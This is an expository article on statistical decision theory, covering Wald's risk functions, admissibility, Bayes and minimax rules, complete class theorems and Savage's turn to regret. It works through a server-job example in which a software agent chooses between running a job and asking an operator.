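# Choosing a decision rule for an unknown or shifting environment: Bayes, minimax and admissible rules

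## The decision problem and three ways to judge a rule

Statistical decision theory studies how to choose, before seeing the evidence, a rule for acting on it. An agent (a person, a firm, a piece of software) faces one of several possible environments and does not know which. It observes something whose probabilities depend on the environment, then acts and incurs a loss that depends on the action and the environment. A rule specifies an action for each possible observation, and statisticians compare rules by the loss each would incur in each environment.

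Abraham Wald gave the subject its general form in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Earlier statisticians had mostly tested hypotheses and estimated quantities using a single batch of data. Wald put both problems into one framework and let the experimenter gather data in stages. In one of his examples, an inspector samples a factory lot with an unknown share of defective units, then accepts or rejects the lot. The loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true share and the break-even point. Econometricians have since applied the framework to medicine. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, recommends it for choices such as whether to keep a patient at risk of a disease under surveillance or treat aggressively at once.

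Most of the theory uses three standards to judge a rule. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It meets the Bayes standard if it minimizes the average loss across environments, using a given set of weights. It meets the minimax standard if it minimizes the worst-case loss.

### The server job

Suppose a software agent has a job to run on a server. It tested the job a while ago, and someone may have changed the server since. The agent can run the job or stop and ask a human operator.

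A *state* is one possible way the environment could be. This problem has two, unchanged and changed, and the agent does not know which one holds. The *actions* are running and asking. The *loss* $L(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$:

| Action | Loss if unchanged | Loss if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 10 |
| Ask | 3 | 5 |

Before acting, the agent gets an *observation* $x$, which is whether a monitoring alarm sounds or stays silent. The alarm sounds with probability 0.2 if the server is unchanged and 0.8 if it has changed. The agent knows these two probabilities but not how likely a change is in the first place. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, make explicit that Wald's theory likewise assumes the decision maker knows how likely each observation is in each state but not which state is true.

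A *decision rule* $\delta$ is a function from what the agent observes to what it does. (In problems with many steps, people usually call it a policy.) With two observations and two actions there are four such functions, from "always run" to "ask only when the alarm is silent". To compare them we need the *risk function*, a rule's expected loss written as a function of the state:

$$R(s,\delta)=E_s\big[L(s,\delta(x))\big]$$

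The expectation runs over the observations, with the state held fixed. So a rule's risk in the server job is a pair of numbers, one for each state, and nothing so far tells the agent how to weigh one against the other. Take the rule "ask only on an alarm". If the server is unchanged, the alarm sounds with probability 0.2 and the agent pays 3 for asking; otherwise it runs the job and pays nothing. If the server has changed, the agent asks with probability 0.8, at a cost of 5, and runs with probability 0.2, at a cost of 10. The same arithmetic gives all four:

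| Rule | Risk if unchanged | Risk if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 10 |
| Always ask | 3 | 5 |
| Ask only on an alarm | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask only without an alarm | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 |

(The alarm is free here. In Wald's version the risk also includes the expected cost of gathering the data, which matters once the agent can pay for another look.)

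The agent may also leave the choice of rule to chance. A *randomised rule* picks among other rules $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k$ with fixed probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and its risk is the weighted sum of theirs:

$$R(s,\delta^*)=\sum_i p_i\,R(s,\delta_i)$$

A rule that tosses a fair coin to choose between "always run" and "always ask" therefore has a risk of 1.5 if the state is unchanged and 7.5 if it has changed. Young (2014) concedes in *Fundamental Theory of Statistical Inference* that such rules may look artificial, but they can have a lower worst-case risk than any rule that doesn't randomize, as an example below shows.

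### Dominance and admissibility

The least controversial comparison needs no weighing of states at all. A rule $\delta$ *dominates* a rule $\delta'$ if

$$R(s,\delta)\le R(s,\delta')\ \text{for every } s,\quad\text{and}\quad R(s,\delta)<R(s,\delta')\ \text{for at least one } s.$$

A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. In the server job, asking only when there is an alarm dominates asking only when there is no alarm, because 0.6 is below 2.4 and 6 is below 9. The second rule does worse because it uses the alarm backwards.

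The other three rules are admissible, even against randomised competitors. "Always run" is the only rule with zero risk on an unchanged server, because any rule that sometimes asks has a positive risk there. "Always ask" is the only rule that reduces the risk on a changed server to 5. "Ask only on an alarm" has the lowest sum of the two risks. The sums are 10, 8, 6.6 and 11.4, in the order of the table. A rule that dominated "ask only on an alarm" would need a sum below 6.6, but the sum for any randomised rule is a weighted average of these four numbers, so it can't be below 6.6.

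Mixing admissible rules doesn't always give an admissible rule. The coin toss above, at (1.5, 7.5), is worse in both states than "ask only on an alarm", at (0.6, 6). But any mixture of "ask only on an alarm" with either "always run" or "always ask" is admissible.

Dominated rules can look perfectly sensible. Wald considers an experimenter who must decide whether the mean of a normal distribution is below zero, after nine observations with variance 1. One rule goes by the sign of the sample average, the other by the sign of the sample median. With a loss of 1 for a wrong decision, and no loss either way when the true mean is within a small margin of zero, the two rules have equal risk inside the margin and the average has lower risk everywhere outside it. The median rule is inadmissible. (This depends on the normal distribution being right. If it isn't, the calculation no longer applies.)

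One can object to using expected loss at this stage. On a changed server, asking only on an alarm has risk 6, which is the average of losing 5 four times in five and 10 the rest of the time. An agent that cared about the median loss would see no difference on such a server between this rule and always asking. Manski and Tetenov find no compelling reason to look only at the mean, and they propose a version of admissibility that compares whole distributions of loss. They also prove that the two versions agree whenever the loss can take only two values in each state. The server job meets this condition, so its list of admissible rules is the same under both versions. It is still an open question whether the mean is the right summary for choosing a rule from that list.

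### Why no rule is best in every state

Almost no decision problem has a rule with the lowest risk in every state. For any state, there is a rule that ignores the observation and always takes the action that is best in that state. Its risk there is the lowest loss any rule could achieve. A rule that was best everywhere would have to match each of these rules in its own state, which means always taking the best action for the true state. That is possible only if one action is best in every state or the data reveal the state; otherwise, risk functions cross.

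An example from Kasy (2026), in *Statistical decision theory*, shows the crossing with infinitely many states. An agent sees one draw $x$ from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean $\mu$, and must estimate $\mu$; the loss is the squared error. For rules of the form $\alpha+\beta x$ the risk is

$$R(\mu,\delta)=\beta^2+\big(\alpha+(\beta-1)\mu\big)^2.$$

Reporting the observation itself ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$) has risk 1 whatever $\mu$ is. Reporting half of it has risk $0.25+0.25\mu^2$, which is below 1 when $\mu$ is within about 1.73 of zero and above 1 beyond that. Always answering zero has risk $\mu^2$.

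That last rule is admissible because its risk is zero at $\mu=0$, and only a rule that always answers zero can match it there. Admissibility is therefore a weak requirement. It excludes dominated rules, but a rule that ignores the evidence can still meet it. Young describes it as the "absence of a negative attribute". Manski and Tetenov write that dropping dominated rules is uncontroversial, but that there is no consensus on how to choose among the rest.

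### Averages, worst cases and regret

Any further criterion has to turn a risk function into a single number. The usual candidates are easiest to see in a problem without data, which comes from the lecture notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*. A commuter must choose how to get to work without knowing the weather. The losses are:

| State | Car | Bike | Public transit | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
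| Rain | 3 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Sun | 5 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

Staying home is inadmissible. The other three options are all admissible, and the choice among them depends on the criterion.

The first candidate is an average. A *prior* $\pi$ is a probability distribution over states that the agent holds before observing anything, and a *Bayes rule* is a decision rule that minimises the risk averaged over it:

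$$r(\pi,\delta)=\sum_s \pi(s)\,R(s,\delta)$$

With a continuum of states, the sum becomes an integral. A Bayes rule is different from Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating probabilities. A commuter who assigns sun a probability of 0.9 should cycle, for an average loss of 0.8. At even odds, transit is best, with an average loss of 3.5, and when rain has a probability of 0.9, the car is best, with an average loss of 3.2. The criterion gives a clear answer once there is a prior, so the difficulty is in obtaining the prior. Wald thought that in many problems we either cannot assume a prior exists or do not know what it is. He studied Bayes rules anyway, largely because they are closely linked mathematically to the admissible rules.

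The second candidate needs no prior. A *minimax rule* is one whose highest risk over all states is as low as possible, so it attains

$$\min_\delta\,\max_s\,R(s,\delta).$$

Without randomising, the commuter faces a worst-case loss of 5 whether they choose the car or transit. If they instead take the car with probability 3/5 and transit otherwise, their expected loss is 3.8 in either weather. Randomising therefore lowers the worst-case expected loss by 24%, but the commuter may still lose 5 on any given day.

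Minimax treats a large loss as equally bad whether or not anyone could have avoided it. *Regret* corrects for this. It measures how much worse a rule does in a state than the best that could have been done there:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(s,\delta)=R(s,\delta)-\min_a L(s,a)$$

A *minimax regret rule*, a criterion that dates from 1951, is one whose highest regret over all states is as low as possible. The least possible loss is 3 in rain and 0 in sun, so the car has regrets of 0 and 5, the bike 5 and 0, and transit 2 and 2. The car and transit tied on worst-case loss, but transit has the lowest worst-case regret of the pure options, at 2 against 5 for the other two.

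For an agent with a prior, the same rules are optimal whether it uses loss or regret, as *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) notes. Regret subtracts a term that depends on the state but not on the rule, so the subtraction lowers every rule's average by the same amount. Switching from loss to regret only makes a difference to agents who judge rules by their worst case.

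It also measures the size of mistakes, which error rates alone do not. Manski complains that clinical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is, regardless of how much patients lose in either case. A rare error with a large loss can matter more than a common one with a small loss, and a threshold on error rates does not take this into account.

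### Three kinds of ignorance

So far "the agent does not know the state" has covered situations that differ a good deal in practice.

The simplest case is a fixed state. The share of defective units in Wald's lot stays the same while the inspector samples, and it does not depend on the inspector's rule. More data from the lot bring the inspector's estimate closer to the true share, which is still the same when the decision takes effect.

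In the next case the state changes between building and use. Statisticians and engineers call this *distribution shift*, meaning that the distribution an agent meets in use differs from the one it was built or trained on. More data from the old distribution may then not help. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies policies that learn by imitating an expert, points out that even with infinite training data a policy can do arbitrarily badly in situations that never arose in training. As in the server job, the remedy it studies lets the policy stop instead of acting. The policy should rarely stop in the environment it trained on, and whenever it acts in the new one it should match the expert.

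Different parts of a decision problem can shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of shift in a small grid world where an agent must reach a target. One moves the starting position from the bottom edge to the right edge, a second makes the stationary obstacles move, a third cuts the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1, and a fourth displaces the agent's view by one cell. For software agents that call external tools, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes shifts in user requests, in the tools and in the feedback the tools return, and argues that these shifts cascade from one step to the next.

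Wald's scheme can handle such changes if the designer includes them in the list of states, as the server job does with "changed", but this covers only the changes someone thought of. It also assumes that the alarm's error rates, 0.2 and 0.8, have not drifted since they were measured. The agent may also cause the drift. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents' actions can alter their environment and set up feedback loops, in which case the state is no longer independent of the rule.

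The dependence is strongest when an opponent chooses the state. If an intruder controls the server's configuration and has studied the agent's rule, the past frequency of changes is a poor guide to the next one, because the intruder can respond to the rule. The loss also depends on what the opponent sees before choosing. Suppose a malicious weather-maker faces the commuter who chooses by tossing the coin. If the weather-maker must commit before the coin lands, the commuter's expected loss is 3.8. If the weather-maker sees the coin first, it can send sun whenever the commuter takes the car and rain whenever the commuter takes transit, so the coin doesn't help and the loss is 5 every time.

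Wald modeled the fixed state as an opponent's choice too. He set up the decision problem as a two-person game in which "Nature" picks the state, the experimenter picks the rule, and each side gains what the other loses. He acknowledged that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter cannot know its choice. He did not base the theory on that attitude, because the mathematics of the game also yields results about admissible rules that hold whether or not there is an opponent.

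## 1939–1950: Wald's theory and the complete class theorems

Wald published a first outline of his theory in 1939. It introduced the loss function (which he called a weight function) and the risk function, and studied Bayes and minimax rules. He dates the link with game theory to a later paper, from 1945.

The 1939 outline covered only non-randomised rules applied to a single batch of data. But Wald allowed any set of actions, which was enough to unite problems that statisticians had been treating separately.

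### Testing and estimation as one problem

Testing a hypothesis means choosing between two actions, accepting it and rejecting it. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. In states where the hypothesis is true, a test's risk is the probability of rejecting it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who built the standard theory of tests, called this the test's size. In states where the hypothesis is false, the risk is the probability of accepting it, which is one minus what they called the test's power. So size and power describe the same risk function over different states.

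In estimation, the statistician has one action for each value the unknown quantity could take. If the loss is the squared error, the risk of an unbiased estimator (one whose average equals the true value) is its variance, so the older search for unbiased estimators with the smallest variance is a special case of Wald's theory. The theory also covers confidence intervals. If the loss is 1 when the interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise, a 95% interval has a risk of 0.05 in every state.

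By 1950 Wald had extended his theory to the design of experiments. An agronomist with $m$ varieties of a crop and a square field of $m^2$ plots might want to know $m^3$ yields, one for each variety on each plot, but can plant only one variety per plot. R. A. Fisher's solution was to randomly pick a Latin square, a layout in which each variety appears once in every row and column. In Wald's terms, this is a randomised choice of which yields to observe.

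The loss from accepting a false scientific hypothesis is hard to quantify, so Wald suggested scoring such decisions simply as right or wrong. When one kind of error causes deaths and another only financial loss, the statistician can set an upper limit on the probability of the first kind and apply the theory to the rules that meet that limit.

### Priors as moves in a game

John von Neumann, who developed the theory behind Wald's game against Nature, let each player choose at random among the available moves. Nature does this by drawing the state from a probability distribution, so its randomised moves are exactly the priors. A Bayes rule is the statistician's best reply to a given prior.

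Priors therefore enter the mathematics whether or not the statistician believes that Nature draws states at random.

### Complete and essentially complete classes

A set of decision rules is a *complete class* if, for every rule outside the set, some rule inside dominates it. A statistician can therefore ignore the rules outside the set. Erich Lehmann introduced the idea and found the first example, for testing whether a single parameter has a specified value.

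An *essentially complete class* satisfies a weaker condition: for every rule outside it, some rule inside has risk at least as low in every state. The inside rule may only tie. Suppose the server's monitor also shows whether the current minute is odd or even, which has nothing to do with the server's state. One rule always runs the job in even minutes and asks only on an alarm in odd ones. Another ignores the clock and tosses a fair coin between the same two policies. The two have identical risks, and nothing dominates either. A class that keeps the coin and leaves out the clock can be essentially complete, but it can't be complete. (In one of his 1947 papers Wald wrote "complete" for what he later called "essentially complete", so anyone reading the early work has to check which he means.)

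If a smallest complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules, but it may not exist. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives an example with no data and no unknown state, in which the agent names a positive number $a$ and loses $1/a$. A larger number always loses less, so every rule is inadmissible.

### The finite case, step by step

Nothing like that can happen when there are finitely many states, observations and actions, in which case there are also finitely many *pure* rules, meaning rules that do not randomise. The finite case is fairly realistic. In *On Experiments*, van Rooyen (2025) mostly uses finite sets, reasoning that a digital computer has only finitely many states.

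The finite complete class theorem shows that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior and that the Bayes rules form a complete class. The proof is mostly geometric.

A rule's risks in the $n$ states are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space, called the rule's *risk point*. In the server job $n$ is 2, and the pure rules have the risk points (0, 10), (3, 5), (0.6, 6) and (2.4, 9), where the first number is the risk on an unchanged server.

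If the agent can also choose between rules at random, a mixture's risk is the weighted average of the risks of its rules, so mixing two rules can reach every point on the line segment between their risk points. The set $S$ of all risk points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its points. It also has flat sides and finitely many corners, and in the server job it is a parallelogram.

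Take an admissible rule with risk point $a$, and let $Q$ be the set of points below $a$ in every coordinate. A rule with a risk point in $Q$ would dominate the admissible rule, so $S$ and $Q$ have no point in common. $Q$ is also convex.

A standard theorem of geometry states that a hyperplane (in two dimensions, a straight line) separates any two convex sets with no point in common. In symbols, there are weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

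$$\sum_i w_i x_i\ge c\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S,\qquad \sum_i w_i y_i\le c\ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } Q.$$

None of the weights can be negative. If $w_i$ were negative, lowering the $i$-th coordinate of a point in $Q$ would raise its weighted sum. The coordinate can go down without limit while the point stays in $Q$, so the sum would eventually exceed $c$.

The point $a$ belongs to $S$, and points of $Q$ come as close to it as one likes. Its weighted sum is therefore both at least $c$ and at most $c$, so it equals $c$, and no point of $S$ has a lower sum. Now divide each weight by the total of all the weights. The results are non-negative and add up to 1, which makes them a prior $\pi$, and

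$$\sum_i \pi(s_i)\,a_i\ \le\ \sum_i \pi(s_i)\,x_i\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } S.$$

No rule has a lower average risk under $\pi$, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule for $\pi$.

The argument doesn't require anyone to hold beliefs about the states, because the prior is just the direction of the hyperplane, which gives the rates at which the rule trades risk in one state for risk in another.

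To prove completeness, we take an inadmissible rule with risk point $x$. We then choose a point with the smallest sum of coordinates among the points of $S$ that are no higher than $x$ in any coordinate. Such a point exists because $S$ is closed and bounded (the argument fails in the $1/a$ problem because $S$ isn't closed there). No point of $S$ dominates the chosen point, because a dominating point would also be no higher than $x$ in any coordinate and would have a smaller sum. The chosen point is therefore admissible, so it differs from $x$ and dominates it. By the first part, it is the risk point of a Bayes rule.

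### Which priors fit the server job

Let $p$ be the prior probability that someone has changed the server. The average risks of the three admissible pure rules are

| Rule | Average risk | Bayes for |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | $10p$ | $0\le p\le 3/23$ (0.130) |
| Ask only on an alarm | $0.6+5.4p$ | $3/23\le p\le 12/17$ (0.706) |
| Always ask | $3+2p$ | $12/17\le p\le 1$ |

The inadmissible rule, asking only without an alarm, averages $2.4+6.6p$ and is never the lowest.

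Bayes' theorem gives the same boundaries and makes their origin clearer. Let $q$ be the agent's probability of a change after it has observed an alarm or silence. Running has an expected loss of $10q$ and asking has an expected loss of $3+2q$, so asking is better when $q$ exceeds 3/8, or odds of 3 to 5. An alarm is four times as likely on a changed server as on an unchanged one, so it multiplies the odds of a change by 4, and silence divides them by 4. Asking is therefore better after an alarm if the prior odds were above 3 to 20 ($p=3/23$), and after silence if they were above 12 to 5 ($p=12/17$).

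At a boundary two rules tie, and so does every mixture of them. An agent that tosses a coin between "always run" and "ask only on an alarm" is a Bayes agent only when $p = 3/23$.

### Priors that rule states out

By the theorem, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. The converse holds if the prior gives every state positive probability. Suppose another rule dominated a Bayes rule for such a prior. It would have lower risk in at least one state and no higher risk in the others. Since every state has positive weight, its average risk would also be lower, which contradicts the fact that a Bayes rule minimizes average risk.

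The argument fails if the prior gives some state probability zero, because a rule can then do needlessly badly in that state without raising its average loss. For example, the server agent might have a third action, running the job without a backup, with a loss of 0 on an unchanged server and 20 on a changed one. An agent with $p=0$ is indifferent between running with a backup and without one, so "always run without a backup" is a Bayes rule for $p=0$, even though "always run" dominates it.

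A Bayes rule for a prior with zeros can still be admissible. *Decision Theory* also proves that a Bayes rule is admissible whenever it is the only Bayes rule for its prior. In the original server job, "always ask" is the only Bayes rule for $p=1$, so it is admissible.

The two directions do not generally combine into an equivalence, because an admissible rule need not be Bayes for any open-minded prior, meaning one that is positive on every state. Suppose a forecaster must announce a probability $p$ that a coin will land heads, and loses $(1-p)^2$ if it does and $p^2$ if it lands tails. A forecaster who always announces 0 loses 1 on heads and 0 on tails. No other forecast, and no mixture of forecasts, has zero expected loss on tails, so nothing dominates this rule and it is admissible.

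Now give heads a prior probability $q$. The average loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q-2qp+p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. Announcing 0 is therefore a Bayes rule only if $q=0$, that is, only for a forecaster who has ruled out heads. Even at $q=0.01$, announcing 1% has an average loss of 0.0099, against 0.01 for announcing 0.

The shape of the set of risk points causes the problem. When the forecaster moves from 0 to a small $p$, the loss on heads falls by about $2p$ and the loss on tails rises by only $p^2$. The ratio of the fall to the rise grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. So if the prior puts any positive weight on heads, however little, some small $p$ has a lower expected loss than 0.

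If the forecaster can instead announce only whole percentages, the smallest step up from 0 is 1%, which by the formula above lowers the average loss only if $q$ is above 0.5%. Announcing 0 is then a Bayes rule for every prior with $q$ up to 0.5%, including some open-minded ones.

The same thing happens in any problem with finitely many states and finitely many pure rules. The directions that lead from an admissible point into $S$ form a cone with flat sides. Because this cone is closed and contains no direction that lowers one risk without raising another, the separating hyperplane can be tilted until all its weights are positive. So the "if and only if" is true in these problems.

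Even with finitely many states and actions, an admissible rule may be Bayes only for a prior that gives some state zero probability. This can happen when the observation is continuous, because there are then infinitely many pure rules. For example, a test might have to decide which of two normal distributions, with different means and the same variance, produced a measurement. Always choosing the first is admissible, since only that rule has zero risk when the first is the true one. But if the second has any positive prior probability, a sufficiently extreme measurement would make it the better guess, so always choosing the first is Bayes only for a prior that rules the second out. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, set out to describe exactly the admissible rules when there are finitely many distributions and decisions.

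### The minimax theorem and least favourable priors

So far the geometry has used the corner of $Q$ at an admissible point. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-case risk that any rule can achieve, and put the corner at $(V,\dots,V)$ instead. No rule has a risk below $V$ in every state, so a hyperplane again separates the two sets, and its weights again give a prior. Under this prior every rule has an average risk of at least $V$. That proves von Neumann's *minimax theorem* for decision problems with finitely many states and pure rules:

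$$\min_\delta\max_\pi r(\pi,\delta)=\max_\pi\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta)$$

On the left side, the statistician chooses a randomised rule first and Nature responds with the worst prior for that rule. On the right side, Nature chooses a prior first and the statistician responds with a Bayes rule. The player who moves second has the advantage, so the left side is never lower than the right. By the theorem, this advantage disappears when both players can randomise, and the two sides are equal.

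For the commuter from the previous section, whose best mixture of car and transit has an average loss of 3.8 in either weather, both sides of the equation are 3.8. If the probability of rain is 3/5, the car and transit both have an average loss of 3.8 and the bike 4.8, so no choice can average less than 3.8. Without randomising, the two sides differ, because a commuter who must choose before seeing the weather can lose 5, while one who sees it first loses at most 3.

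A prior that attains the maximum on the right is a *least favourable prior*: even the best rule has a higher average risk under it than under any other prior, or at least as high. Call it $\pi_0$, and let $\delta_0$ be a minimax rule. The average risk of $\delta_0$ under $\pi_0$ can't exceed its worst-case risk, which is $V$, and $V$ is also the lowest average risk that any rule has under $\pi_0$. So $\delta_0$ attains that lowest average. **A minimax rule is a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior.**

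A Bayes rule is not always minimax. With a 3/5 chance of rain, always taking the car is a Bayes rule for the commuter, but its worst-case loss is 5.

Guessing a prior can also be a quick way to find a minimax rule. Wald notes that if a Bayes rule for that prior has a worst-case risk no higher than its average risk, the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. In the server job, $p=1$ means the agent is certain that someone has changed the server. The Bayes rule for this prior is "always ask", and its average and worst-case risks are both 5. The minimax rule is therefore to ask every time, whatever the alarm does.

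"Always ask" is also Bayes for $p=0.8$, but that prior is not least favourable, because the average risk under it is only 4.6. The least favourable prior gives no weight to the unchanged server, where the risk of "always ask" is 3. Wald proved that in general a least favourable prior puts no probability on the states where a minimax rule's risk is below its maximum.

### What Wald proved, and under which conditions

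Wald proved his results about complete classes by applying minimax rules to an altered game. For any rule $\delta_0$, the altered game scores each rule in each state by its risk minus the risk of $\delta_0$. Since $\delta_0$ scores zero in every state, a minimax rule $\delta_1$ for the altered game scores zero or less in every state. The risk of $\delta_1$ in the original problem is therefore never higher than that of $\delta_0$.

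By the minimax theorem, $\delta_1$ is also a Bayes rule for the altered scores. It remains a Bayes rule for the original losses, because the alteration subtracted an amount that depends only on the state. If $\delta_0$ isn't a Bayes rule, the two rules can't have the same risk function, so $\delta_1$ dominates $\delta_0$.

For example, the fair coin toss between "always run" and "always ask" has risks (1.5, 7.5). In the altered game for this rule, the minimax rule uses "ask only on an alarm" with probability 20/23 and "always run" with probability 3/23. Its risks are about 0.52 and 6.52, so it beats the coin toss by about 0.98 in both states. It is also a Bayes rule for $p=3/23$.

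The method extends to infinite problems wherever the minimax theorem holds, but the theorem fails for some of them. In Wald's example, two players each name a positive whole number, and the higher number wins 1 from the lower. However a player randomises, an opponent who knows the probabilities can name a number large enough to win almost every time. The player who replies can therefore expect to win almost 1, so the two sides of the minimax equation are 1 and −1.

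Wald devoted much of his work from 1947 to 1950 to finding conditions that exclude such cases without excluding ordinary statistical problems. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved for a single batch of data that, under weak conditions, the Bayes rules for all possible priors form an essentially complete class. In another paper that year, he extended the theory to experiments in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to take another.

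For that extension he assumed the set of states is *compact*. Roughly, this means that every infinite sequence of states contains a subsequence that converges to some state in the set. The set of normal distributions with variance 1 and any mean is not compact, because the means can grow without bound. It becomes compact if the statistician restricts the mean to a closed interval. Wald thought this restriction would be acceptable in many applications, but he still wanted to avoid it in the theory.

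Wald largely managed this in 1949, but he had to abandon most of his earlier methods of proof. For discrete observations, he no longer required the set of states to be compact. For continuous ones, he replaced compactness with *separability*, which requires that some countable list of states comes arbitrarily close to every state. The normal distributions satisfy this because one can list those with rational means.

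He also dropped the assumption that the loss varies continuously with the state. That assumption had excluded one of the most common problems in statistics, testing whether a mean is exactly zero. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, the loss from accepting the hypothesis jumps from 0 to 1 when the mean differs at all from zero. He could still prove that minimax rules exist under the weaker conditions.

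In his 1950 book, Wald let the statistician choose at each stage which quantities to observe, as well as whether to continue. The book has two versions of the complete class theorem, both for rules with bounded risk. If the set of states is compact and the loss is continuous, the Bayes rules form a complete class, and a least favourable prior exists. Without those two assumptions, Wald had to enlarge the class to include Bayes rules "in the wide sense". For such a rule, the gap between its average risk and the lowest possible average risk shrinks to zero along some sequence of priors. Compactness prevents a sequence of priors from spreading out over an unbounded range of states and converging to no prior.

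The book's conditions still exclude the familiar problem of estimating a normal mean with squared error. Wald assumed a bounded loss and a compact set of actions, and this problem satisfies neither condition unless the statistician limits the range of the mean and of the estimates. He also wrote that the conditions under which a Bayes rule is admissible had "not yet been thoroughly investigated". Statisticians worked on both problems for the next two decades.

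### Some prior, but which?

Even in the finite case, the theorem gives an agent little help in choosing a prior. All three admissible pure rules in the server job are Bayes rules. If an agent knows only that its rule should be Bayes, it can exclude the backwards use of the alarm and the wasteful mixtures, but it must still choose among always running, always asking and trusting the alarm. Van Rooyen writes that "the key question is *which*" prior, and points out that for an agent that minimises expected loss, this is the same as asking which admissible action to take.

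Inferring a belief from a rule is also hard, which matters for later arguments about what AI agents must believe if they perform well. An agent that asks only on an alarm behaves as if $p$ lay between 0.130 and 0.706, but its designer may have copied the rule from a manual and never thought about $p$. The range also depends on the losses. If the loss from running on a changed server is 20 instead of 10, the same rule is Bayes for $p$ between 1/21 (0.048) and 4/9 (0.444). A prior of 0.6 fits the rule under the old losses but not the new ones, so an observer who sees only the agent's actions and doesn't know the losses can't tell whether 0.6 could describe its beliefs.

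## 1950–1961: Objections to minimax, and the turn to regret

In the server job, the minimax rule is to ask every time, so the agent ignores the alarm. This would hold even if the alarm erred only once in a million times, whether or not the server had changed. Asking only on an alarm would then have a risk of 0.000003 on an unchanged server and 5.000005 on a changed one, against 3 and 5 for always asking. Always asking would still be the minimax rule because its worst-case risk, 5, is below 5.000005.

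The American statistician Leonard Savage objected in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) that minimax can lead an agent to ignore its data. He gave an example in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A person about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 in either case. Using the old one leads to an injury worth 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. The person can test the ladder for free. But if the test can pass a defective ladder, any rule that sometimes trusts the test has a risk above 1 when the ladder is defective, so the minimax rule is to throw the ladder away "no matter what tests tend to show that it is sound".

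Minimax runs into trouble here because it counts unavoidable losses. On a changed server the agent loses at least 5 whatever it does, while on an unchanged one it can keep its loss to 3 or less. The changed server is therefore always the worst case, and an agent that plans only for that case learns nothing useful from an alarm.

Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, solved several prediction problems, and Savage took a striking case from them. A forecaster watches $n$ tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is $\theta$, then announces a probability $\hat p$ of heads on the next toss. The loss is $(1-\hat p)^2$ if it lands heads and $\hat p^2$ if it lands tails, as for the forecaster in the previous section. For a given announcement, the expected loss is

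$$(\hat p-\theta)^2+\theta(1-\theta).$$

The second term remains even if the forecaster knows $\theta$, and it is largest, at 0.25, for a fair coin, so every rule has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. Always announcing 1/2 loses exactly 0.25 whatever $\theta$ is, which makes it a minimax rule. A forecaster who follows this rule still announces 1/2 after a thousand heads in a thousand tosses.

### Subtracting what nobody could avoid

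Savage's remedy was to apply minimax to regret. He called regret "loss" and loss "negative income" because he thought "regret" too emotional a word. He did not claim much originality for the regret version. Wald had always stated the rule in terms of losses, but he considered it typical for the best action in each state to have zero loss, and in such problems the two versions are the same. Savage learned that the regret version was his own idea only when Wald explicitly disavowed it. Wald told Savage that he was tentatively sympathetic to it.

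In the server job the lowest possible losses are 0 on an unchanged server and 5 on a changed one. Subtracting them from the risks gives:

| Rule | Regret if unchanged | Regret if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 5 |
| Always ask | 3 | 0 |
| Ask only on an alarm | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ask only without an alarm | 2.4 | 4 |

Among the pure rules, asking only on an alarm has the lowest worst-case regret, 1. Randomising lowers this slightly. If the agent uses this rule with probability $w$ and always asks otherwise, its regrets in the two states are $3-2.4w$ and $w$. They are equal at $w=15/17$, so the minimax regret rule is to ask only on an alarm with probability 15/17 and always ask with probability 2/17. Its regret is 15/17, or about 0.88, in both states.

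The least favourable prior for regret puts the probability of a change at 12/17, where those two rules tie. Under that prior the alarm is informative enough to be worth using. Minimax regret also gives sensible answers for the ladder and the coin. For the coin, the unavoidable term $\theta(1-\theta)$ drops out, and the minimax regret forecast changes with the number of heads.

Savage also used regret to explain why statisticians sample at random. Someone has three numbered coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and inspecting one coin costs 1. There is also a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. Minimax on losses leads the person to guess "penny" without inspecting a coin, because the tax makes the penny states the worst. The tax and the bonus don't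 affect regret. Without an inspection, the lowest guaranteed regret is 4, from guessing by the toss of a fair coin. Inspecting coin number one raises it to 5, since that coin may not be informative. But if the person inspects a coin chosen at random and guesses that the odd coin is of the other kind, the guess is wrong only one time in three, and the regret is $1+8/3$, or about 3.67, in every state.

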